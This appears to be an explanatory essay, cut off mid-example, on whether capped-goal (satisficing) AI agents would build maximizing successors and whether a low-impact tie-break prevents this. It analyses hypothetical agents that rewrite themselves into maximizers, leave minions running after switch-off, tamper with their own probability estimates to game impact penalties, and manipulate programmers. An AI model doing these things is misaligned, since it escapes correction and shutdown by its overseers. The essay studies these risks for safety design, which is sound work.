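# Does a secondary preference for low impact stop satisfied agents from building maximizing successors?

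## What is a capped goal, and what is the secondary criterion for?

A capped goal is a goal that an agent can meet in full. An agent here is anything that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal. "Make nine paperclips" is capped because a tenth paperclip adds nothing, whereas "make as many paperclips as possible" has no such limit. Paperclips are the stock example in this literature, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes them no matter what happens to people. People who write about capped goals mostly have AI systems in mind, and they hope that an agent that can finish its job will have less reason to do extreme things than one that can always do a little better. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of bounded reward signals in machine learning, cites that hope and tests part of it. On several tasks, learning agents found ways to trigger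 the bounded signal without doing the job it stood for.

Even when the cap works as intended, it only sets how much is enough. There are usually many ways to get enough, and one of them may be to build a second agent with no cap. One proposed remedy is a secondary criterion, a lower-ranked goal that chooses only among plans the primary goal ranks equally. In the proposal discussed here, the secondary goal is to have as little impact on the world as possible.

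### Expected utility and the maximizer

A utility is a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that act, and add up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but burdened with the umbrella has utility 5, being wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. This result depends on the sizes of the utilities, not just their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would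 have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Capping a goal also changes the sizes of the utilities, by flattening them at the top end, and that can change which plan is best.

A maximizer is an agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected value of its goal, and its goal has no level that counts as enough.

### Three designs that share a name

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for behavior that aims for a good-enough level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the target of satisficing as a range of acceptable outcomes. This description is too loose to predict what an artificial agent would choose, and at least three different agent designs are called satisficing.

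A threshold satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that such agents would tend to turn themselves into maximizers. It describes one that values every paperclip equally and has a target of nine. This agent is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A capped-utility satisficer first caps its utility function, then picks the plan with the highest expected capped utility. Armstrong would call this agent a maximizer with a bounded utility function, which is mathematically right because it still maximizes an expectation. However, paperclips beyond the cap add nothing to its utility.

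A probability satisficer accepts any plan that reaches the target with at least a set probability, say 95%. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, show how to express this by scoring an outcome 1 if the desired event happens and 0 if it does not, then requiring an expected score of at least α. The expected score is the probability of the event, so a probability satisficer is a threshold satisficer whose utility takes only two values.

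A commenter under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* proposed a gamble that distinguishes the designs. The agent can take nine paperclips for certain, or a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips and otherwise none. The gamble will almost certainly produce nothing, but its expected yield is $10^{-100} \times 10^{101} = 10$ paperclips.

| Agent | Nine for certain | The gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
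| Maximizer | expects 9 | expects 10 | the gamble |
| Threshold satisficer, level 9 | expects 9, passes | expects 10, passes | either one |
| Capped-utility satisficer, cap 9 | worth 9 | worth $9 \times 10^{-100}$ | nine for certain |
| Probability satisficer, at least nine with 95% probability | probability 1, passes | probability $10^{-100}$, fails | nine for certain |

The threshold satisficer accepts a plan that will almost certainly produce nothing if a small chance of an astronomical number of paperclips raises the expected number to at least nine. In effect, it scores plans by $\min(E[\text{paperclips}], 9)$, which applies the cap after averaging. The capped-utility satisficer scores them by $E[\min(\text{paperclips}, 9)]$, which caps each outcome before averaging, so the astronomical number counts as nine.

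The designs also disagree about more ordinary plans. Suppose a plan has Armstrong's 90% chance of producing ten paperclips and a 10% chance of producing none. It satisfies the threshold satisficer. The capped-utility satisficer values it at only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, less than a guaranteed nine paperclips, and a probability satisficer that requires a 95% chance rejects it.

A capped-utility satisficer can still favor extreme plans, because nothing in the real world is quite certain. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, illustrates this with a machine that wants ten paperclips and nothing else. Even when all ten seem to be finished, it would rather raise its confidence in the count than stop. *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains ideas in AI alignment, describes an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This agent prefers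 a plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance. If converting all reachable matter into pink cars raised the chance even slightly further, it would rank that plan highest. If the agent instead accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance, the pressure toward extremes goes away, but extreme plans remain acceptable because 0.99999999 is also above 0.95.

### Ties, and a rule for breaking them

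An agent is satisfied when it has met its capped goal, or when its current plan meets the goal with the required probability. Usually, many plans would meet the goal with that probability. An agent that needs nine paperclips with 95% probability can bend some wire, buy a box, or build a factory and keep nine of the paperclips it makes. All of these plans are equally good by the standard of the goal.

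Ties also occur in ordinary expected utility theory, which allows an agent to pick any of the tied acts. This hardly matters for a maximizer because exact ties between real plans are rare, as one of Armstrong's commenters observed, but ties are normal for a satisficer. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) concluded that the usual designs leave the agent's behavior underdefined, with many pathological plans among the acceptable ones. Another commenter pointed out there that if "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" lie close together in the agent's search, the agent may well choose whichever it finds first.

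The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing among adequate actions. It could take the first one it finds, though nobody would pick that rule for safety. It could choose at random, which Dima and colleagues consider a useful safety measure in itself because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Or it could rank the tied actions by a secondary criterion.

The candidate secondary criterion is low impact, which means that the agent chooses, among the plans that meet the goal, the one that changes the world least. An impact measure quantifies this change by comparing a plan's results with a baseline, such as the world in which the agent did nothing.

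A comment on *Defining a limited satisficer* states the rule as minimizing $n(x)$ subject to $u(x) > u_0$, where $u$ measures how well plan $x$ achieves the goal, $u_0$ is the threshold, and $n$ measures effort and harm to others. Under this rule, an agent keeping a room at the right brightness would adjust the curtains before considering launching a satellite to block the sun.

This is a lexicographic ordering with a threshold. A dictionary orders words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters match; a lexicographic agent compares plans by its first goal and looks at the second only when the first goal ties. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the version with thresholds. Let $V$ be the expected value of the primary goal under a plan, $\tau$ the threshold and $I$ the plan's impact.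 With two goals, their definition comes to this: plan $x$ beats plan $y$ if

$$\min(V_x, \tau) > \min(V_y, \tau),$$

or if those two numbers are equal and $I_x < I_y$. Below the threshold, then, the agent still tries to get as close to its goal as it can. Impact comes in only once $V$ reaches $\tau$, or when two plans fall short by exactly the same amount.

The secondary criterion needs a threshold on the first goal to have much effect, as some made-up numbers for the pink car show. Doing nothing has probability 0 of producing a pink car, and impact 0. Using one can of paint has probability 0.97 and impact 2. Painting a thousand cars has probability 0.9999 and impact 500. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent uses one can. Without the threshold, it paints a thousand cars, because any gain on the first goal outranks any loss on the second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and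 Oberman, 2025) stresses this feature of lexicographic goals and recalls the known result that no single utility number can reproduce such an ordering. A capped-utility satisficer therefore gets very little from a secondary criterion, since a tiny difference in probability will nearly always break the tie first. The criterion helps only if the agent treats all options that are probable enough as tied.

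The order of the goals matters as much as the threshold. If low impact came first in the pink-car example, the agent would do nothing. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks low impact above the task in a design for agents that accept shutdown and correction, so that the limits on impact win whenever the two conflict. The full order is deference to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, low impact and, last, a bounded task reward. A secondary criterion instead puts the task first, so the agent does the job with as little impact as the job allows.

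Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, built a small agent on the job-first pattern. It crosses a grid to a goal at the lowest cost, where a fast step costs 1 and a slow step costs 2. Crossing a puddle fast splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 if not. Slowing down for a puddle adds 1 to the cost, so an agent that put the task strictly first would splash the pedestrian unless it found a dry route with the same cost. The design therefore includes slack, a set amount of the primary goal that the agent may give up to do better on the second. (Tercan and Prabhu use a journey to distinguish a threshold from slack: "in 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack.) The agent starts with no knowledge of the side effects and learns the penalties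 from human feedback or from exploring. Averaged over 100 trials, side effects fell significantly. But the agent can only move, so the experiment is evidence about the side effects of its own steps and not about what an agent might build.

Ranking impact second, as the last goal, leaves it uncapped, because Tercan and Prabhu give every goal a threshold except the last. The agent stops pursuing more paperclips at nine, but it keeps reducing its impact for as long as it can find a way. Arbital raises this as a concern because hard minimization tends to exploit any flaw in the impact measure. Dima and colleagues recommend that no safety criterion fully determine the agent's choice, and that the agent favor safer actions only probabilistically.

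### Successors

Here, a "successor" is any agent or self-running process that an agent creates or turns itself into, and that acts after or alongside it. Many authors use "subagent" to mean much the same thing. The agent in Armstrong's 2011 post rewrites its own code, so its successor is its later self. One commenter noted that if its designers prevent this, the agent could build a separate maximizer instead. The same commenter also described a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, which would be very dangerous despite being nowhere near a maximizer.

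A definition limited to agents with their own goals would exclude that last machine. Arbital uses a broader definition that includes even a thermostat, which keeps one part of the world at a chosen temperature after its builder leaves. A thermostat is harmless, and many sensible plans involve leaving something running, so building a successor is not a problem in itself.

Suppose an agent has a capped goal and a required probability of meeting it, and several plans reach that probability. In some, the agent does the job and stops. In others, it also builds a maximizer, hands the job to one, or becomes one. These plans all rank equally under the primary goal, so the agent breaks the tie by choosing the one with the lowest measured impact. The question is whether this tie-break will keep it from building the maximizer.

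## Why would an agent with a limited goal build a maximizer?

A secondary preference for low impact only breaks ties between plans that reach the agent's target, so its effect depends on why the agent would consider building a maximizer. The preference has no effect if a maximizer is the only way to reach the target, but it decides the choice if other plans would also work. The people who first discussed the problem had different cases in mind, which explains some of their disagreements.

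### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* compares two worlds. One contains an agent that maximizes a utility function $U$. The other contains an agent that is the same in every respect, except that it satisfices $U$. Writing $E$ for the expected value, he claims that

$$E\big(U(\text{there exists an agent maximizing } U)\big) \;\ge\; E\big(U(\text{there exists an agent satisficing } U)\big).$$

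A maximizer does at least as well as a satisficer in expected $U$, because it always takes the option with the highest expected $U$, while the satisficer takes one that is good enough and may be worse. Armstrong allows one narrow exception, for a world in which other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer. A commenter suggested that a satisficer might prefer modest demands because trying to take over the world would arouse opposition, but a maximizer that expected the same opposition could make modest demands too.

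Suppose the satisficer has some strategy $S$ that would reach its target. It can carry out $S$ itself, or it can turn itself into a maximizer, which will do at least as well. If $S$ is complicated and the transformation is simple, becoming a maximizer is easier. Armstrong expects the transformation to be simple for a self-improving agent, since such an agent already rewrites its own code. He concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have found very good rules against this transformation.

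The inequality shows that a maximizer would get at least as much expected $U$, but a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips and a plan that yields nine has no use for more. The transformation's advantage is that it is easy, but a threshold satisficer has no stated preference for easy plans either. The argument needs a further assumption about how the agent searches. One commenter proposed that a satisficer takes the first good-enough option it finds, so Armstrong's conclusion follows if easy options come up first and self-transformation is one of them.

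Another commenter asked why an agent whose expected utility was already high enough would not just stay as it is. The reply was that becoming a maximizer meets the target, while staying a satisficer might not. If staying a satisficer were enough, the agent would remain one forever and never make a paperclip.

The argument also depends on the satisficer judging its plans by expected $U$. A commenter objected that a satisficer might turn down risky lottery tickets that a maximizer would buy, and Armstrong answered that this caution makes it worse at maximizing expected $U$. His answer is correct, but it supports his argument only if the agent cares about expected $U$. A successor that gambled on an astronomical number of paperclips would serve a probability satisficer badly. If such an agent wanted a maximizer at all, it would want one that maximized the probability of reaching nine paperclips.

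### Sally and the game show

One reader questioned whether the satisficer needs to rewrite itself at all, since it could just act like a maximizer if that were the best way to reach its target. A commenter called BruceyB answered with an admittedly contrived example in which the rewrite is necessary.

Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 expected paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips and the game ends. If she wins, the host offers her 9 paperclips, and if she turns those down she gets 10 instead. She knows all of this in advance.

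She also knows herself. If she wins the toss, the offer of nine will meet her target and she will take it. Her expected number of paperclips as a satisficer is therefore

$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5,$$

which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the nine and take the ten, so if she becomes one before the toss, she can expect

$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 9.$$

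Rewriting herself meets the target and staying as she is does not, so she rewrites herself.

The problem arises because Sally applies her threshold twice, once to the whole game and again after the toss. When the host offers nine paperclips, she no longer counts the chance that she could have lost, so nine seems like enough. She has to stop her later self from reasoning this way, but she can do that without becoming a maximizer in general. A single new rule, "turn down the first prize", would also raise her expectation to nine. The example shows that a satisficer can have a reason to change itself, and that becoming a maximizer is one way to do it.

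Commenters noticed that Sally would not need to rewrite anything if she chose a whole strategy at the start and stuck to it, as agents do under updateless decision theory. Armstrong saw this as bad news because such a satisficer would already act like a maximizer. But Sally would do so only because her target is the highest expectation the game allows. With a target of 8.5, both strategies would meet it. Another commenter noted more generally that when several strategies clear the threshold, a satisficer of this type can still use its original tie-breaking rule, so it stays closer to a satisficer than to a maximizer.

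### Tyler's minions

In a comment under Armstrong's post, Tim Tyler wrote that a simple and effective way to satisfice is often to build a "maximising resource-gathering minion", which may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied. He thought this was the real problem, rather than satisficers wanting to become maximizers.

In *Stopping Superintelligence*, an earlier essay that he dates to 2009, Tyler asks how to build a powerful agent that switches itself off at a set time, on request, or when it has finished a task. He thinks this is reasonably tractable, but points out that it is hard to say what has to be off, because machines can build other machines and set them to work, or hand tasks to existing agents. People could switch off the original machine and then face "an army of its minions and hired help" still working on the original task.

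Tyler gives several reasons for an agent to build this army. Helpers make the agent more powerful. They also protect it before it is switched off, because an agent with widely spread sensors and actuators is harder to stop by attacking its center. And if the agent cares about the state of the world after it is switched off, it has a reason to leave something behind to manage it.

Making the agent indifferent to everything after a certain date is an obvious fix, but Tyler thinks it would let the agent push its problems past that date. If the agent cares about nothing after 2100, it will not take proper care to protect the world of 2101 from its waste products. It would also have no reason to clean up a minion that is still running in 2101. Tyler's remedies center on making the agent treat its minions as part of itself.

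Tyler's agent also differs slightly from Armstrong's. In the 2011 discussion, he described it as maximizing until it meets some criterion and then stopping, and added that people usually want the criterion met quickly. Another commenter replied that this makes the agent a maximizer of speed. If so, it has good reason to recruit as much help as it can while it works, and no reason to dismiss that help once it finishes.

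This worry is harder to dismiss than Armstrong's because it assumes less. It requires only that the agent find delegation useful and that its goal not cover what the delegate does later. The agent doesn't need to be able to edit its own code or to value maximizing for its own sake.

### Yudkowsky: a maximizer passes the test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a weaker claim that leads to the same problem. His Arbital article is about what he calls mild optimization, which means doing a job adequately without pushing toward an extreme. If the pink-car agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success can modify itself, he writes, "replacing yourself with a maximizer is probably a satisficing solution." The agent could choose this plan without wanting to be a maximizer, because the plan only has to meet the 0.95 threshold.

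Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of making decisions, and reflectively stable if it also rejects other ways, so that it will not replace itself with a different kind of agent. He holds that satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of building another satisficer but may approve equally of building a maximizer.

Armstrong went further in his 2017 post *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, writing that satisficers are not even consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximizers. The two positions are compatible if they concern different agents. Yudkowsky's satisficer judges whole policies, so it can pick "win the toss, then hold out for ten" and never needs to rewrite itself, while Sally judges each move as it comes.

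An agent can also start to maximize through smaller changes than a full rewrite. According to Arbital, a program often has to choose from a ranked list of possible solutions, and taking the top one is just as easy as taking a good one at random. An agent could add many such steps without ever deciding to build a successor. Yudkowsky would expect a satisficer to stay mild only if all its thinking ran on fixed, known algorithms that do not maximize, and if it could not set up any computation outside itself more complicated than a pocket calculator.

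Building a second agent need not take much effort either. Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently capable person eventually gets lazy and starts building an AI to do the work, since that takes only limited effort. So a rule against trying too hard could favor building a successor that works very hard.

He saw some progress in the quantilizer, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor that picks at random from, say, the top 1% of possible outcomes. A quantilizer narrows the possible outcomes to that fraction and no further. Becoming a maximizer would narrow them more, so a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, is not indifferent between becoming one and staying as it is.

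### Means, insurance and indifference

These arguments involve three different reasons why a limited agent might end up with a maximizing successor.

Sometimes an agent builds a successor to reach a target it has not yet met. Sally is in this position before the coin toss, and so is an agent that builds minions because it cannot gather enough wire alone. The primary goal then gives the agent a reason to build the successor, so a lower-ranked goal can prevent this only if another plan also reaches the target.

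An agent that has apparently met its target might also build a successor to make success more certain, for example by guarding the nine paperclips or counting them again. Any agent that always prefers a higher probability of success has this reason, including the capped-utility satisficer. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* proposed penalizing every paperclip beyond nine to avoid runaway production. The reply was that such an agent would take over the universe to check that there were exactly nine and to stop itself from making a tenth by accident. It might even take over and put all its precautions in place first, then make the nine paperclips just before the heat death of the universe. Armstrong mentions a milder case in a postscript, in which a satisficer with limited computing power could become a maximizer as a precaution because it may be unsure that it can work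 out all the right strategies in advance.

A threshold satisficer has much less reason to guard against failure. Its rule only requires it to find a plan that meets the threshold, not to stay satisfied afterward. Someone in the discussion reported trying and failing to define a "continuously satisficing agent". One difficulty is that an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold can blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it gets there. After that, it can't learn anything that would lower its expected utility.

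The remaining case is indifference, where plans that include a maximizer tie with plans that do not. A secondary preference for low impact is meant to break this tie, and it has no desire for a maximizer to overcome. But indifference can still be dangerous. If most acceptable plans leave something powerful running, an agent that picks among them arbitrarily will usually pick one that does.

### What happens when the cap goes inside the utility function

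One commenter thought that Armstrong's result came from a bad description of the satisficer. Armstrong gave it a maximizer's utility function and then added an external rule to stop at nine. The commenter compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible but is restrained by laws he can suspend whenever he likes, and so would suspend. In the commenter's view, if being satisfied is part of what the agent wants, it belongs in the utility function, and the agent then no longer wants to become a maximizer.

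The commenter's formula set the agent's utility equal to the expected number of paperclips, capped at nine. The commenter said this agent "would be indifferent between being a satisficer and a maximiser". Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, and that the argument was now about words.

The result depends on where the cap goes, so this is more than a question of wording. The commenter's formula caps the average, as a threshold satisficer does, so Sally could adopt it and still raise her score from 8.5 to 9 by rewriting herself. Another commenter described what amounts to a capped-utility satisficer. That version does remove her motive to rewrite herself, as does a target stated as a probability.

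| How Sally judges the game before the toss | If she stays as she is | If she becomes a paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected paperclips, target 9 | 8.5, fails | 9, passes |
| Expected paperclips, each outcome capped at 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Probability of at least nine paperclips | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, the tenth paperclip is worth nothing to Sally, so she gains nothing from a successor that would hold out for it. The objection therefore refutes the claim that satisficers in general want to become maximizers.

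Putting the cap inside the utility function removes the agent's motive to make extra paperclips, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid building a maximizer. Suppose an agent whose utility is capped at nine paperclips has two plans. It can make nine paperclips, lock them in a drawer and stop, or it can do the same and then switch on a maximizer that makes more paperclips out of everything except the drawer. If the drawer is perfectly safe, both plans are worth exactly nine, so the agent is indifferent between them. If the drawer is not perfectly safe, the agent prefers whichever plan protects it better, and that could easily be the one with the maximizer.

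### A satisficer with an upper limit

The commenter who wanted the cap inside the utility function also suggested a stricter version, in which the agent gets a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would strictly prefer to stay as it is, because a maximizer would overshoot. Armstrong later developed a similar idea. The doubly bounded satisficer in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* has a utility function $U$ and two limits, $q < r$, and it looks for actions that keep expected utility between them:

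$$q \le E(U) \le r.$$

If the limits are 9 and 12 paperclips, a plan that yields 10 is acceptable, but a plan to become a paperclip maximizer is not, because its expected yield is in the billions.

In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, a companion post, Armstrong explains why the upper limit can rule out the maximizer's plan. An ordinary satisficer scores a plan 1 if its expected utility reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The maximizer's plan has the highest expected utility, so it scores 1 whenever any plan does. With two limits, a plan also scores 0 if its expected utility is above $r$, so the maximizer's plan can score 0 while others score 1.

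The protection depends on where the limits are. In Armstrong's example, the agent sees two numbers, each drawn at random from between 0 and 1, and chooses which becomes the value of $U$. If the limits are just on either side of 1/2, the agent can choose at random. If they are just on either side of 2/3, it has to take the larger number essentially every time, because the larger number averages 2/3 and no policy can do better on average. The doubly bounded agent then acts as a maximizer. An upper limit helps only if it is below what a maximizer could get.

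Between those cases, the agent can behave in ways that no maximizer would. One of Armstrong's policies takes the larger number if both are above 1/2 and otherwise chooses at random. He gives its average as 19/48, but this is a slip, since choosing at random every time already averages 24/48. The larger of two numbers from the upper half averages 5/6, so the correct figure is

$$\tfrac14\times\tfrac56+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac{25}{48}.$$

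His point still holds after the correction, because no utility function can represent the policy. The policy treats every number above 1/2 as equal to every number below 1/2, which would make all the numbers equal, yet it prefers the larger of two numbers above 1/2.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* describes a stranger case. Three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. One action, chosen at random, will become unavailable, and the agent must choose between the other two. It could decide to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These preferences are circular, but they give an expected utility of (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is within the agent's range. Of the eight ways to fix its choices in advance, only this one and its reverse meet its goal.

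Armstrong says that the design is not directly useful for anything and that it is unstable. If the three utilities are 0, 4 and 11, the agent may have to choose between 0 and 4, neither of which is acceptable, so it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand, much as Sally does. In the comments, he expects such agents to turn into something else very quickly. Even in a world with no uncertainty, the agent could turn itself into a maximizer of a new function that is 1 when $U$ is between the limits and 0 otherwise. The design does rule out an immediate change into a maximizer of $U$.

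The agent can also keep its expected utility down by being wasteful. If $U$ runs from 0 to 1 and the limits on expected utility are 0.8 and 1, a policy with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0 is acceptable, because its expected utility is 0.9. The agent could therefore follow an extreme policy most of the time and deliberately waste enough to bring the average down. Armstrong concedes that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer on this point.

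A later research project on agents with target values ran into the same problem. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* considers an agent that must restore the pre-industrial climate by returning global mean temperature to its old average. A crude version could meet this target in expectation by choosing at random, with carefully set odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

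Such an agent can also benefit from ignorance. Suppose it wants its estimate of some probability to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a videotape would settle the question. According to a reply under the companion post, the agent does well not to watch the tape. If its estimate is 0.3, it might have an unreliable witness watch the tape and describe it vaguely, which could make the estimate more likely to end up in the range.

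Limits on the spread of outcomes would deal with some of this. An ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect average out to a normal climate, but their variance is very large. A commenter suggested setting a range for the variance as well as for the average, and Dima and colleagues propose that an agent with a target range should favor actions with low-variance outcomes. Their algorithm can also narrow the target range as the task goes on. An agent that starts as an ordinary satisficer, with no upper limit below the maximum, may therefore acquire such a limit later and avoid maximizing in more situations.

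However, these limits apply only to $U$, so a successor can maximize something else. An agent that makes ten paperclips and then switches on a staple maximizer, with orders to leave the paperclips alone, still has ten paperclips, with zero variance.

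## Why might a preference for low impact prevent it?

A preference for low impact covers everything in the world, so a plan that turns a continent into staples ranks low under it even if the agent's goal concerns only paperclips.

Arbital's *Low impact* uses the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks keep multiplying and pouring water into a cauldron that is already full. The hope is that an agent that preferred low impact would fill the cauldron and stop. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) cites Yudkowsky's proposed task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and doing nothing else. A preference for low impact is meant to keep the agent from doing anything else.

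### The argument

An agent with this secondary preference discards every plan that falls short of its target, then chooses the plan with the least impact from the rest. Suppose one remaining plan meets the target and stops, while a longer version adds a step in which the agent switches on an unbounded maximizer. The longer plan may meet the target just as well, but exceeding the target doesn't improve its score on the primary goal. It also has far more impact, because the maximizer will use whatever resources it can reach, so the agent chooses the shorter plan.

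For this, the agent only needs to recognize that an enormous change is larger than a small one. It doesn't need a list of dangerous machines or much knowledge of what people value. The impact measure can also be inaccurate. If one plan has a thousand times the impact of another, a measure that gets the ratio wrong by a factor of a hundred still ranks them correctly. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that the measure has to be accurate for small impacts, but for large ones it only has to steer the agent back toward small ones.

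### Four plans for nine paperclips

In this invented example, an agent must make nine paperclips with a probability of at least 0.95, and it has four plans.

| Plan | Probability of nine paperclips | Impact | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: make the paperclips and stop | 0.96 | 1 | yes |
| B: make the paperclips and leave a maximizer running | 0.999 | 1,000 | yes |
| C: leave all the work to a maximizer | 0.999 | 1,000 | yes |
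| D: do nothing | 0 | 0 | no |

Plan D has the least impact, but the agent discards it because it misses the target. The other three plans satisfy the primary goal equally well, so the agent chooses plan A, which has by far the least impact of the three.

The result depends on plan A meeting the target. If making the paperclips directly worked with probability 0.94, only B and C would meet the target, and the agent would start a maximizer despite the impact of 1,000.

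A more common design combines the task and the impact into one score. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write it as

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the value of the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ sets how much the penalty matters. They put a bound on $u$ so that the agent cannot make up for a huge penalty with a huge gain. With the numbers above, and $u$ equal to the probability of success, plan A beats doing nothing if $\mu$ is below 0.96 and beats the maximizer plans if $\mu$ is above about 0.00004.

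That is a comfortable range, but designers would not know where it was. They could start with a $\mu$ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designers might take a million steps through values at which nothing happens, then skip the safe range on the next step and land in the dangerous one.

The secondary criterion has no $\mu$ to tune. Plan A beats plan B at any exchange rate between impact and success, because B's extra success has no value to the agent. But no amount of impact will make the agent give up the task. If B, C and D were the only plans, an agent with $\mu = 0.01$ would do nothing, since B and C would each score 0.999 − 10, while an agent that puts the task first would still do the task.

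### What has to be true for plan A to win

The primary goal must be fully satisfied at 0.95, so that 0.999 is no better than 0.96. Otherwise B and C beat A before impact is considered, because the maximizer serves as insurance. Arbital suggests that the broomsticks overfill the cauldron for this reason, to be as certain as possible that it is full. A threshold of 0.95 removes this incentive because the agent then treats 0.96 and 0.999 as equal and chooses by impact.

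For the preference to work, the agent also has to judge the impact of whole plans from the start. Suppose it begins to care about impact only once it has its nine paperclips. Under plan C, the maximizer is already running by then and the agent has nothing left to do. Its remaining actions have no impact, just as under plan A, so the two plans tie. Plan B also ties with them if the agent switches the maximizer on before it finishes the paperclips.

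The end of a whole plan is less obvious if the agent will receive more tasks later. Arbital describes a problem that Armstrong noticed, in which two agents share a task and either would take over if the other did nothing. Each compares the world with what would happen if it did nothing itself, and concludes that it has almost no impact. An agent could create this situation by building its own backup during one task. The backup adds no impact to that task if the pair take the same steps that the agent would have taken alone. In the next task, each can count its own impact as almost zero because the other would have done the task anyway.

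An agent that planned across all its tasks might foresee this, but according to Arbital, it would also have new reasons to interfere. It might influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact, or set up a weather-control system during the first task so that nothing it did later would disturb the weather. In a more extreme case, the agent spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

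The weather-control system in these last examples is itself a successor, and the agent would build it because of the preference for low impact. The argument for the remedy, however, assumes that a successor adds to a plan's measured impact. If there were a plan E with probability 0.96 and a measured impact of 0.5, because a vast machine held everything else still, the agent would choose it over plan A. A paperclip maximizer would not lower measured impact in this way, so the argument still works against the successor it was meant to rule out.

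Finally, the impact score must include what the successor does. Nearly all of plan B's score of 1,000 comes from the maximizer, so a measure that leaves this out will score B about the same as A. According to Naiff and Goel, measures based on the state of the world automatically include the successor's effects, but measures based on the agent's own abilities can miss them.

An exemption could also remove the maximizer's effects from the impact score. A strict minimizer might try to prevent consequences that people want, such as noticing that their cars are pink. An agent told to cure cancer with minimal impact could even kill people to keep the death rate constant. Designers might therefore exempt everything that follows from completing the task. Arbital objects that this would also exempt pink paint made of self-replicating machines. The exemption could cover plan C's maximizer too, if the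 designers counted whatever it did next as a consequence of the finished job.

### Would the agent keep the preference?

A secondary preference for low impact also breaks the tie between staying a satisficer and becoming a maximizer, the tie that makes satisficers unstable in Yudkowsky's sense. If becoming a maximizer has an impact of 1,000 and staying a satisficer has less, the agent prefers to stay as it is.

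Armstrong and Levinstein give a similar argument about an agent that can rewrite itself. Because the agent is committed to low impact, it will ensure that its future copies have an impact at least as low. They add that this "does not feel fully reassuring". The agent calculates the penalty with its own probability estimates, and if these are carelessly defined as, in effect, "the output of that box over there", it could alter the box to change the estimates instead of changing its behavior.

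They are also concerned, more generally, that an agent will try to change any goal that is not a utility function. A threshold with a tie-break is not a utility function either. Sally's coin toss in the previous section shows how a threshold can give an agent a reason to rewrite itself, and adding a tie-break would not remove that reason.

### Aspiration-based agents

The closest worked-out design comes from SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Its agents try to keep certain quantities within set ranges, called aspirations. For example, an agent might aim to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP. The project distinguishes this from satisficing, in which the agent stops early even though more would still be better. An aspiration need not involve any quantity that is better when higher.

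Usually, many policies can meet an aspiration, while only one or a few maximize a given function. The team uses this freedom to favor safer actions. This is the same basic idea as a secondary criterion, but the team adds a method for applying it one step at a time.

#### Passing the target forward

The team's online series, *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, explains the method with a household robot that shops for apples. The robot can stay home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a 2/3 chance of arriving before closing time. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Its target is an average of 2.5 apples.

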